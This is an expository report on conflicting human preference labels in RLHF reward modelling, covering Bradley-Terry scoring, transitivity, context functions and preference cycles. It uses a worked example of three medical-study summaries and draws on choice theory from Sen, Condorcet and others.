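# Conflicting pairwise preferences, context, and the limits of specifying a context function

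## Pairwise preferences, reward models and the example used throughout

Learning from pairwise preferences trains a language model on people's choices between its replies. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then use the scores to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a sum or a piece of code, a program can often check the answer, and developers can train on the result. They use comparisons where no such check exists. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder.

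The method assumes that, for a given prompt, one reply is better than the other, but which one is better often depends on something else too. For example, a terse technical answer may suit a doctor but be useless to the doctor's patient. The context is whatever the preference depends on beyond the prompt and the reply being scored, and comparison data usually don't record it. Two annotators with different readers in mind can therefore sensibly give opposite labels to the same pair, and the data will show only a contradiction.

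### Collecting comparisons

Preference data is made up of queries, each consisting of a prompt and two candidate replies, from which a judge picks the better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of about 40,000 queries from the chip maker NVIDIA. The researchers took prompts from people's real conversations with chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to judge every pair of replies. Each annotator graded the pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to justify the grade. The scale had no zero, but annotators could declare both replies invalid.

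Lambert lists other interfaces: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale with no tie (which Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models), and a thumbs up or down. Almost everyone then reduces the grades to a single bit, marking one reply "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Wang and colleagues removed some disagreement before training. For each query, they kept the three labels that agreed best with one another, discarded the query if even those three lay more than two grades apart, and averaged the rest. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2. The two +2 labels are dropped, and the query enters the dataset as if the annotators had been unanimous. If there are only three annotators, who give −2, −2 and +2, the query is discarded. If they give −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to zero, and queries at zero are not used to train the reward model.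 Wang and colleagues explain that a wide spread suggests an overly subjective task, or annotators who missed something important. That is surely true of many queries, but the rule also discards labels from annotators who made no mistake and pictured a different reader.

### Three summaries of one study

In the invented example used throughout this report, a service receives the prompt "Summarise this medical study" and has three candidate summaries. Summary a is the shortest, b the most complete and c the most readable. The summary may go into a phone alert, a specialist's file or a patient leaflet, but the prompt is the same each time.

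| Context | Share of requests | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | 40% | a, b, c |
| Specialist's file | 35% | b, c, a |
| Patient leaflet | 25% | c, a, b |

We assume that everybody agrees on the order within each context, that nobody makes mistakes, and that annotators picture the three uses in the proportions of the table. All the conflict in the resulting labels then comes from context.

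Between summaries a and b, a is better for the phone alert and the leaflet, and b is better for the specialist's file. If the labels arrive without their contexts, 65 per cent favour a and 35 per cent favour b.

### From choices to scores

Choices between pairs do not yet say how good a reply is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every reply a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

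$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(s(a)-s(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a \succ b$ means that the judge prefers a to b, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the two scores are equal, the probability that the judge prefers a is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when a's score is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it.

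A reward model is a neural network, commonly itself a converted language model, that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out the score. Fitting it means adjusting the network so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each query the training procedure computes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(\text{chosen})-s(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and changes the network's weights to make the total smaller, which pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected one's down. When the labels on one pair conflict, the pushes partly cancel. They balance where the model's probability equals the observed share. For a and b that happens at a difference of $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62 in favour of a. The fit is perfect, in the sense that the model reproduces the 65 per cent exactly. It also puts a above b for the specialist's file, since the score has no input that could distinguish the file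 from the phone alert.

### Training a language model on the scores

The language model now writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the standard objective:

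$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The language model $\pi$ produces reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The best $\pi$ multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

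In this formula, a small $\beta$ greatly amplifies a modest majority. Suppose the starting model writes summaries a and b equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes them in the ratio 65 to 35, the same as the labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{6.2}$ to 1, or almost 500 to 1. The specialists, who make 35 per cent of the requests, would then almost never receive b rather than a.

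Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, it still converts pairwise choices into scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, so it keeps that formula's assumptions about preferences.

### Transitivity

The assumption that matters most for conflicting preferences is transitivity: whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Any rule that gives each reply one number and prefers the higher number imposes it, whether or not the rule uses Bradley-Terry. The proof takes two lines:

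$$s(a) > s(b) \quad\text{and}\quad s(b) > s(c)$$
$$\text{therefore}\quad s(a) > s(c)$$

Preferences derived from numerical scores must be transitive, so if a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, a must be preferred to c. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the strength of the preference for a over c. If 70 per cent of judges prefer a to b and 70 per cent prefer b to c, the two score differences add up, and the model must predict that 84 per cent prefer a to c.

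Economists have a classical justification for single scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity. Lambert notes that RLHF relies on this theorem and argues that essentially none of its conditions hold for the preferences annotators express, which drift over time, depend on framing and context, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex.

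A reversal between two options does not by itself break transitivity. Transitivity fails only with a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which needs at least three options. Once the labels lose their contexts, preferring a to b for the phone alert and b to a for the specialist's file is a contradiction, because no order of a and b agrees with both. But one score difference can still reproduce any split between two replies, as the 0.62 did above. Three replies produce three pairwise shares, while their scores have only two independent differences, since the third follows from the other two. Reversals from several contexts can therefore combine into a pattern that no scores fit.

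### What two opposite labels can mean

Suppose one annotator marks a as better than b and another marks b as better than a. The dataset then contains one label for each ordering, and at least four different situations could have produced these two labels.

The annotators may have had different uses in mind. One may have pictured a phone alert and the other a specialist's file, and they would have agreed if both had known where the summary was going. This is a context reversal, in which a single person would give both labels, one for each use. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday examples: the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer about etiquette may depend on where the user lives.

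Two annotators may also disagree when both know that the summary is for a leaflet, because one puts brevity first and the other completeness. Each would give the same answer a month later. The wording of the instructions can hide such lasting differences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so each consistently answers a slightly different question.

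Most data cleaning treats conflicting preferences as random error, such as an annotator misreading a paragraph or clicking on the wrong side. Collecting more labels fixes this if the errors have no consistent direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that condition. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Errors that cancelled out would not have changed so many majorities.

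An annotator may also have no real preference, either because the replies seem equally good or because they have no opinion, but still be required to answer. Survey researchers have known about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems salient. There is no sharp line between these preferences and context reversals, since what is salient can change with the situation.

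The four cases need different remedies. When a preference reverses with context, the model should be given the context. When people have lasting differences, developers can either serve them separately or decide openly how to weigh their preferences. Errors call for more labels, and where there is no preference, a tie should be recorded. Pooling pairs with opposite preferences can also cause the model to learn the wrong features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes early experiments in which such mixing led the models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

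Yet we cannot distinguish these situations from the labels alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous labels from a form that forces a choice. An even split fits a population in which everyone wavers at random, one in which half always choose a and half always choose b, and one in which nobody has a preference and everyone answers by coin toss. We can detect lasting differences by asking the same annotators again, and missing preferences by letting them abstain. The model does not represent context separately, so an annotator who always pictures a phone alert will look like someone with a lasting preference for brevity, and one who pictures a new use each time will seem to waver at random.

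### How often annotators agree

Papers on preference learning often put agreement between annotators at about 65 per cent. Pitis and colleagues use this figure, which comes from two 2023 sources. More recent figures for expert judges are a little higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Because two people choosing at random would agree half the time, Fleiss' kappa is more informative. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and was 0.428 for these experts.

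Haste does not seem to explain the gap. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced practitioners compare finished work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, but agreement was only 70.8 per cent, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement.

Agreement varies considerably with the task and how it is counted. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 per cent agreement on 300 sampled pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the public MultiPref dataset and found that two experts judging the same item on a five-point scale disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, though a scale with more options leaves more room to disagree. Wang and colleagues report a high weighted kappa of 0.89, but they computed it after removing the outlying labels and the most contested queries, so it describes the cleaned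 dataset and is weak evidence of how often people agree.

An agreement rate also differs from the size of the majority. If every query split its judges in the same proportion, 71.4 per cent agreement would correspond to majorities of about 83 to 17. In the summaries example, 65 per cent of the labels favour a over b, and two annotators drawn at random agree on that pair only 54.5 per cent of the time ($0.65^2 + 0.35^2$). Differences in context can therefore push agreement below the rates that the expert studies found, even if the annotators make no errors and have the same tastes.

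It is much harder to say how much of the real disagreement comes from each source. Jha looked at the MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2 per cent of these, the two groups chose opposite winners. Two labels are weak evidence of a group's consensus, so chance could explain this apparently lasting difference between kinds of people. If all four annotators chose at random, the two pairs would oppose each other on half of the items where each pair agreed internally. Random choices on just under a fifth of these items would therefore be enough to produce the same figure.

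Repeated judgements are more direct evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Because the sample is small, the overall figure could be off by ten points either way. At face value, the participants agreed with their own earlier judgements no more often than the experts in the other studies agreed with one another. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between those two rates measures lasting differences between people only when both rates come from the same queries. Here they come from different tasks and different judges.

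## What a context is and what a context function has to do

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1967) described preferences that change with the circumstances as non-basic value judgements. A value judgement is non-basic for a person if some change in their beliefs about the facts would make them revise it, and basic if no change would. Putnam (2004) discusses Sen's examples in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Suppose someone says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. Their judgement is non-basic if they would take it back on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. The judgement against killing a human being is basic for someone who could not justify killing in any factual situation.

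Pitis and colleagues apply the distinction to preference data and argue that many queries, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgement. "Summary a is better than summary b" is non-basic, because an annotator who learns that the summary is going into a specialist's file will reverse it. If developers train on such labels, the model may learn whatever the annotators happened to assume.

Pitis and colleagues quote a broader wording of Sen's, in which a basic judgement applies "under all conceivable circumstances". The two wordings give different results for an annotator who picks the shorter summary at the end of a long shift. The circumstances have changed, but the annotator's beliefs about the study, the reader and how the summary will be used have not. The 1967 wording therefore separates changes in the judge's beliefs about the request from changes in the judge.

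### Kinds of context

At least seven kinds of context can reverse a preference between two replies. All the examples below are invented.

| Kind of context | Example of a reversal |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the request | The short summary is better for a phone alert, the complete one for a specialist's file |
| Person asking | A doctor needs the exact doses, a patient needs to know what to do |
| Person judging | One annotator puts brevity first, another completeness |
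| Stated criterion | Annotators pick c if the question is which summary reads best, and b if it is which omits least |
| Time | The summary that recommends a drug is better until the regulator withdraws the drug |
| Other options on offer | An annotator picks a over b when there are only two summaries, and b over a when c is there too |
| Way the question is put | Annotators pick a when told to choose one to send, and also pick a when told to choose one to discard |

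These kinds overlap, since readers can often tell from the purpose of a request who the answer is for. They also differ in how directly they settle the preference. One prompt in a dataset that Pitis and colleagues built asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours the essay with verified nutritional facts and historical data, and another favours the essay that considers the economic impact on the food industry. The dataset also contains scenarios, such as a high school student writing the essay for a nutrition class, from which the reader has to work out the criterion. Pitis and colleagues also use user profiles, which apply to many prompts at once and so give less information about any one of them.

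Judgements on a single criterion are often more stable than overall preferences. An annotator can think c is more readable than b in every context and still prefer b for the specialist's file. Sen called a judgement such as "this one is nicer" non-compulsive, meaning that it gives a reason for choosing something but other reasons, such as the price, can outweigh it. In many context reversals, the annotator still sees the same strengths in each summary but weighs them differently.

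The purpose, reader, criterion and date stay the same whichever replies the judge is comparing, but the other available options change with the pair. This makes them a pair-dependent context, which is harder to fit into a formal definition.

### The two parts of a context function

Pitis and colleagues start from the user's intent $i$, meaning everything the user wants from the reply. A reply $y$ has utility $u(i,y)$ for that intent, and these utilities serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The user writes a prompt $x$, which only partly specifies the intent. Many intents could have led to the same prompt, some more probably than others. Pitis and colleagues divide the possible intents into groups, and each group is a context $z$, such as the phone alert in the summaries example. A context function then has two parts:

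- the context assignment $p(z \mid x)$, which is the probability of context $z$ given prompt $x$;
- the utility $u((x,z),y)$, which measures how good reply $y$ is for prompt $x$ in context $z$.

To score a reply when the context is uncertain, they take the average over contexts:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,u((x,z),y)$$

For the summaries, the context assignment is 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Suppose that in each context the best summary has utility 2, the second 1 and the worst 0. The averages are

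$$u(x,a) = 0.40\cdot 2 + 0.35\cdot 0 + 0.25\cdot 1 = 1.05$$
$$u(x,b) = 0.40\cdot 1 + 0.35\cdot 2 + 0.25\cdot 0 = 1.10$$
$$u(x,c) = 0.40\cdot 0 + 0.35\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 2 = 0.85$$

Summary b has the highest average utility, although 65 per cent of the labels rank a above b. Its utility is one point lower than a's in two contexts and two points higher in the third. But the result is fragile, because if a's utility for the phone alert were 2.5, its average would rise to 1.25, above b's.

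How replies rank within each context therefore doesn't determine the best reply to an ambiguous prompt. If the context is known for certain, a context function only has to rank the replies correctly. Otherwise, it also has to measure how much better one reply is than another, on a scale that is the same in every context. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the majority within a context would give this difference, provided that judges are equally noisy in all contexts. In the example, the judges are unanimous within each context, so their choices don't give a finite estimate of it.

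Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the intents. Pitis and colleagues describe two extremes. If the intents aren't divided, the context function is an ordinary reward model. At the other extreme, a context could include which reply is preferred. The second part of the function would then be trivial, but finding the context would be as hard as writing the right answer. Between these extremes, they use the same notation to split a reward model's error into a mistake about the context and a mistake about the preference within it.

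The assignment $p(z \mid x)$ depends only on the prompt, so each reply to a prompt gets a single score $u(x,y)$, and the resulting preferences must be transitive. This rules out pair-dependent context. To include it, the assignment would have to be $p(z \mid x, M)$, where $M$ is the set of replies being compared. Reply $a$ could then score differently against $b$ than against $c$, and transitivity would no longer be guaranteed.

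### Contexts that justify and contexts that only cause

The formula accepts anything as a context, including the annotator's fatigue, but fatigue affects a preference very differently from the reader's profession. A summary that includes doses and side effects is more useful to a specialist, who may act on them. A tired annotator may pick summary a only because it is quicker to read, and an annotator who saw a first may pick it for that reason alone. Neither fatigue nor the order of the summaries changes how useful they are to the reader.

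A context justifies a reversal if it changes how well the replies serve the purpose for which the judge is comparing them. If it changes the verdict but not how well the replies serve that purpose, it merely causes the reversal.

Sen's idea of factual assumptions helps to tell the two apart. He gives the example of the judgement that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output. This judgement rests on a theory about what causes inflation, so refuting the theory gives a legitimate reason against it. Its defender may then fall back on a more fundamental judgement, that the government should do nothing that leads to inflation. The preference for b in a specialist's file may similarly rest on the belief that the specialist will have nothing else to consult. If the annotator learns that the full paper is attached, a may become the better choice. Learning a fact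 like this would not change a preference that comes from a's position on the screen.

The setting can give a reason to choose differently even when the probabilities stay the same. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, compare a game of Russian roulette with a bail hearing. In the game, the player survives with probability 6/7 with one revolver and 5/6 with the other, so the first is clearly better. At the hearing, 6/7 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if the court demanded cash bail, and 5/6 if it released them without bail. If what would happen to an arrestee under bail is independent of what would happen under release, cash bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases, about 14 per cent, and causes a rearrest in 5/42, about 12 per cent. A court that gives a prevented rearrest half the weight of one it has caused will prefer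 release, since half of 14 is less than 12. That is a reasonable way to treat coercion by the state, but applying the same weights to the revolvers would mean choosing the one more likely to kill the player.

A context function should include the contexts that justify reversing a preference and leave out those that only cause a reversal. A model that learned both would write shorter summaries whenever it predicted that the annotator would be tired. Developers usually deal with contexts that only cause reversals by changing how they collect labels, for example by showing each pair in both orders or shortening annotators' shifts.

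But the same kind of context in the table can be a reason in one case and only a cause in another. If the reader is tired, fatigue is a good reason to prefer the short summary. An annotator's lasting preference for brevity is a good reason if the annotator will read the summary, but a poor one if somebody else will.

### When the other options matter

Some preference reversals look irrational until we know the reason for them. *Choosing and Describing* (Neumann 2007) discusses Sen's example of a guest who always picks the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large and a small slice, the guest politely takes the small one. When the host adds an even larger slice, the guest takes the one that was previously the largest. These choices violate contraction consistency, the principle that a third option should make no difference to the preference between the first two. But the guest has a good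 reason for them, which is to avoid taking the largest slice.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something external to the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept this and show how to add the norm to the standard theory. They use another of Sen's examples, a diner who won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one of two. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that may not be chosen from it. Here the list has one entry:

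$$N=\big\{(\{\text{nothing},\ \text{apple}\},\ \text{apple})\big\}$$

The diner picks the best option that the norm allows. With one apple in the basket, the norm allows only "nothing". With two, it also allows either apple, and the diner takes one because they prefer an apple to nothing. The same preference therefore explains both choices. For a context function, this means some contexts may restrict which replies are acceptable without changing their utilities.

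The method works for any list of prohibitions, however arbitrary. If a person chose at random and we forbade, on each menu, everything except what they chose, their behaviour would satisfy the theory. Bossert and Suzumura do not claim that every norm is desirable, and their formalism cannot show whether a norm is a good reason for a choice.

A menu can also carry information, which Sen calls its epistemic value. In another of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura describe, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the second offer reveals something about the host. Zeng and Zahn (2015), in *Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice*, discuss a similar case from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa. A diner chooses salmon over steak, but on another visit, when the menu also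 lists frog legs, chooses steak. The choices fit both of the explanations Zeng and Zahn give, that the diner knows something the observer does not or is simply choosing incoherently.

Information and politeness have different consequences for preference data. Suppose b mentions a risk of liver damage that a and c leave out. An annotator comparing a with c may be quite happy with a, but think much less of it after seeing b. The omission is a fault in a whether or not the annotator sees b, so the better-informed judgement should apply to every comparison. The guest's reason for refusing the slice, by contrast, disappears when a larger slice is offered.

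Philosophers tell a joke about their colleague Sidney Morgenbesser, who is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress comes back to say there is also cherry. "In that case," he says, "I'll have the blueberry." The joke works because cherry pie seems to give no reason to switch from apple to blueberry. But suppose the restaurant bakes cherry pie only on days when it gets a delivery of fresh berries. Then his switch would make sense, even though he made the same choices.

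A group can behave like Morgenbesser even if every member is consistent. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, give the example of Florida in the 2000 presidential election, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore and Ralph Nader. If most of Nader's voters preferred Gore to Bush, as seems plausible, a majority of all voters preferred Gore to Bush, and Nader's candidacy changed the winner. The same can happen with the three summaries. Between a and c, 60 per cent of annotators choose c, because c is better for the specialist's file and the leaflet. If the annotators see all three and name the best, a wins with 40 per cent, against 35 for b and 25 for c. No annotator has changed their mind about a and c. The reversal comes from how the votes are counted, so adding b gives no reason to rank a above c.

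One could try to deal with all these cases by describing the options in more detail, so that "the largest slice" and "the second-largest slice" are different options even if the cake is the same. Neumann favours fuller descriptions, but Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic rule for when an option stays the same from one menu to the next.

### Framing and regret

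In a framing effect, people choose differently when only the description of the options changes. In the classic demonstrations, which concern public health programmes, people tend to choose the certain result when they read how many lives each programme will save, and the gamble when they read the same results as numbers of deaths. The change of wording gives them no reason to change their choice.

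However, two wordings used with annotators may not be equivalent. Annotators who answer "Which summary is better?" and "Which summary could a patient follow?" differently are responding to a new criterion. Before treating a reversal as a framing effect, researchers have to check that both wordings mean the same thing.

The Allais paradox is harder to classify. Koch and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, who offered people two choices:

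| | Riskier option | Safer option | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | Safer |
| Second choice | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | Riskier |

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If only the money matters, no utilities for $3,000 and $4,000 can explain both majorities, because the first requires $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$ and the second requires the opposite.

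Regret offers an explanation. Suppose that people also care about what the other option would have paid:

$$\text{utility} = y + 1 - e^{-\lambda (y-y')}$$

Here $y$ is the payment received, $y'$ is the payment from the rejected option, and $\lambda$ is positive. When $y'$ is larger than $y$, the exponential term becomes a penalty for regret. With $\lambda = 0.003$, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 subtracts about 8,100 points, whereas getting $1,000 more than the other option would have paid adds less than one point. Koch and colleagues report that this formula can reproduce both choices if the two lotteries are independent.

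Whether the reversal is justified then depends on whether regret should count. Someone choosing for themselves will have to live with the regret, so it is a real consequence of the choice. An annotator choosing a summary for a patient can't justify the reversal this way. Regret also depends on the rejected option, so it is a pair-dependent context. Koch and colleagues show that preferences that depend on the menu in this way can violate transitivity.

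### Asking the judge

One possible test is to tell the judge about the context and ask whether they endorse the reversal. An annotator who chose a for the phone alert and b for the specialist's file would presumably stand by both choices. An annotator who learns that they chose whichever summary came first would probably want to withdraw at least one choice. The cake-eating guest passes the test by explaining the rule of politeness. Morgenbesser fails unless he knows something about the berries that justifies switching. People who made the majority choices in the Allais experiment might pass or fail, depending on what they think about regret.

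Sen considered a similar test for whether a judgement is basic. As Putnam recounts, Sen first suggested asking the person. The answer may not be conclusive, because nobody has considered every conceivable situation. Asking about particular hypothetical cases can show that a judgement is non-basic, but no number of cases can show that it is basic, because the next one might overturn it. Similarly, endorsement can show that a particular context matters to the judge, but not that the list of relevant contexts is complete.

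One might object that the endorsement is another judgement, open to the same influences as the original choice. People are also good at finding reasons for a choice after making it. An annotator who chose option a because it came first may sincerely explain that a is crisper, and endorse the choice.

But the test requires a reason for the reversal, and a reason for one choice is not a reason for both. The annotator may have chosen a because it is crisper, but that does not explain why they chose b when b came first. To endorse both choices, they would have to believe that coming first makes a summary better, and people cannot adopt such a belief at will. Putnam says of reasons in general that he can decide to follow the result of a coin toss but cannot decide to sincerely accept that an argument is good. Asking the annotator again on another day, in different words, would guard against influences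 on the endorsement itself.

This reply works well for order and fatigue, but not when the judge holds a bad principle. An annotator might prefer the simplest summary whenever the reader has a foreign name, and defend the practice when asked. The test shows that this annotator treats the name as a reason, not that it is a good one. Sen's method of looking for the factual assumption can go further. If the annotator believes that people with foreign names read English poorly, we can check that belief against the actual readers, and the preference loses its justification if the belief is false.

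## How reversals across contexts become cycles, and why repairing a cycle requires a context

In the summaries example, every annotator has a consistent order for each use and could explain why the order changes from one use to another. The labels still contradict one another once the service pools them. To find the pooled shares, we take each preference and add up the contexts in which it holds:

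| Preference | Phone alert (40%) | Specialist's file (35%) | Patient leaflet (25%) | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | yes | no | yes | 65% |
| b over c | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| c over a | no | yes | yes | 60% |

Most labels favour a over b, most favour b over c, and most favour c over a. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking of the three summaries agrees with all of them, and a reward model that gives each summary one score cannot reproduce them.

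*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this effect to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, and to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Those cycles came from voters who disagreed with one another, but in the summaries example contexts take the place of voters, so one person can produce a cycle alone.

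*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes such a person, the advisor of a student called Jim. Jim meets her three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places on campus. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she has been picking whichever place is closer to where she teaches that day. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and her order is transitive from each building.

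### Cycles from two contexts

Jim's advisor needed three buildings because two contexts can't produce a cycle when every pair gets the same mix of them. The more common context determines all three majorities, and its own order has no cycle. If the two contexts are equally common, every pair on which they disagree is a tie.

Two contexts are enough to produce a cycle when different pairs are compared in different contexts. Suppose the service collects its labels in two batches. In the first, annotators compare a with b and b with c, and the instructions mention a phone alert. In the second, they compare c with a, and the instructions mention a specialist's file. Everyone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. These unanimous choices form a cycle, even though nobody's order is cyclic in either context.

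This could easily happen by accident, for example if a developer rewrites the guidelines and then adds a new reply to an old prompt. Separating the labels by batch would then remove the cycle.

### The most that independent contexts can explain

The strength of a cycle is limited if the context does not depend on the pair. Any strict order of the three summaries satisfies at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because the first two imply a over c, which contradicts the third.

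Now let $p(z)$ be the probability of context $z$ and $n(z)$ the count for the order in that context. Each pooled share is the total probability of the contexts in which the statement holds, so the three shares add up to the average count:

$$P(a \succ b)+P(b \succ c)+P(c \succ a)=\sum_z p(z)\,n(z)\;\le\; 2$$

In the summaries example, the sum is 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.00, exactly at the limit, because each of the three orders satisfies two of the statements. If all three shares were 0.75, the sum would be 2.25, and no number of contexts could explain that unless the context varied with the pair. The same argument applied to the opposite cycle shows that the sum must be at least 1.

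Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent condition, called the triangle inequality. In their story, a second advisor, Bob's, chooses the alumni center over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His majorities look sensible, and Jim considers switching to him. But he picks the coffee shop over the alumni center 30 per cent of the time, so the sum is 2.1. If he were choosing by distance, he would be closer to the alumni center than to the library on 90 per cent of days, and closer to the library than to the coffee shop on 90 per cent of days. Both would be true on at least 80 per cent of days, so he would choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time. The context explanation therefore fails for Bob's advisor even though his majorities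 are transitive, while it fits the first advisor, whose majorities form a cycle.

A sum above 2 doesn't prove that context varies with the pair, since mistakes can also produce it if they are more common on some pairs than on others. If judges pick the wrong option with probability $e$ on every pair, each share moves towards one half and a sum of 2 falls to $2-e$. But suppose a judge always prefers the alumni center to the library and the library to the coffee shop. The judge would produce exactly the figures for Bob's advisor by erring 10 per cent of the time on each of those two pairs and 30 per cent of the time between the alumni center and the coffee shop.

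Passing the test is weak evidence too. For three options, some mixture of orders can reproduce any shares whose sum lies between 1 and 2, which covers two thirds of all possible combinations. Choices made by coin toss pass, with a sum of 1.5. The test is stricter with more options, since the shares for five options must satisfy 20 such inequalities.

The test also needs many labels. If the true shares are all 0.75 and each pair has 20 labels, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the expected value of 2.25 is only one and a half standard errors above the limit. With 100 labels per pair, it is more than three standard errors above. Datasets with three to five labels per pair, such as the one Wang and colleagues describe, have too few to run the test for a single prompt. The summaries example is exactly at the limit, so about half of all samples from it would exceed 2 by chance. The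 standard statistical test gives wrong results at the boundary, so Regenwetter and colleagues use one designed for limits of this kind.

### When the pair changes the context

When context depends on the pair, all three shares can reach 1, so the limit of 2 does not apply. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) describes one way this can happen. A person comparing two options may look only at the features that stand out between them. Different features stand out in each pair, so the person effectively changes the criterion from one comparison to the next.

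In their model, option $i$ has the value $U_{ik}$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. The set $\tau(i,j)$ contains the features that the judge uses to compare $i$ with $j$:

$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(U_{ik}-U_{jk})\Big)$$

If $\tau$ contains every feature for every pair, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Bower and Balzano propose that $\tau$ contains only the few features on which the two options differ most.

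Suppose the three summaries have these invented values:

| | Brevity | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose the judge compares two summaries only on the feature where they differ most, and all weights are 1. Summaries a and b differ by 8 on brevity and by 4 on each of the other features, so the judge goes by brevity and picks a. Between b and c the largest difference is in completeness, and b wins. Between c and a it is in readability, and c wins. Each of these choices has a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, so the three probabilities add up to almost 3. The purpose, the reader and the judge are the same in all three comparisons.

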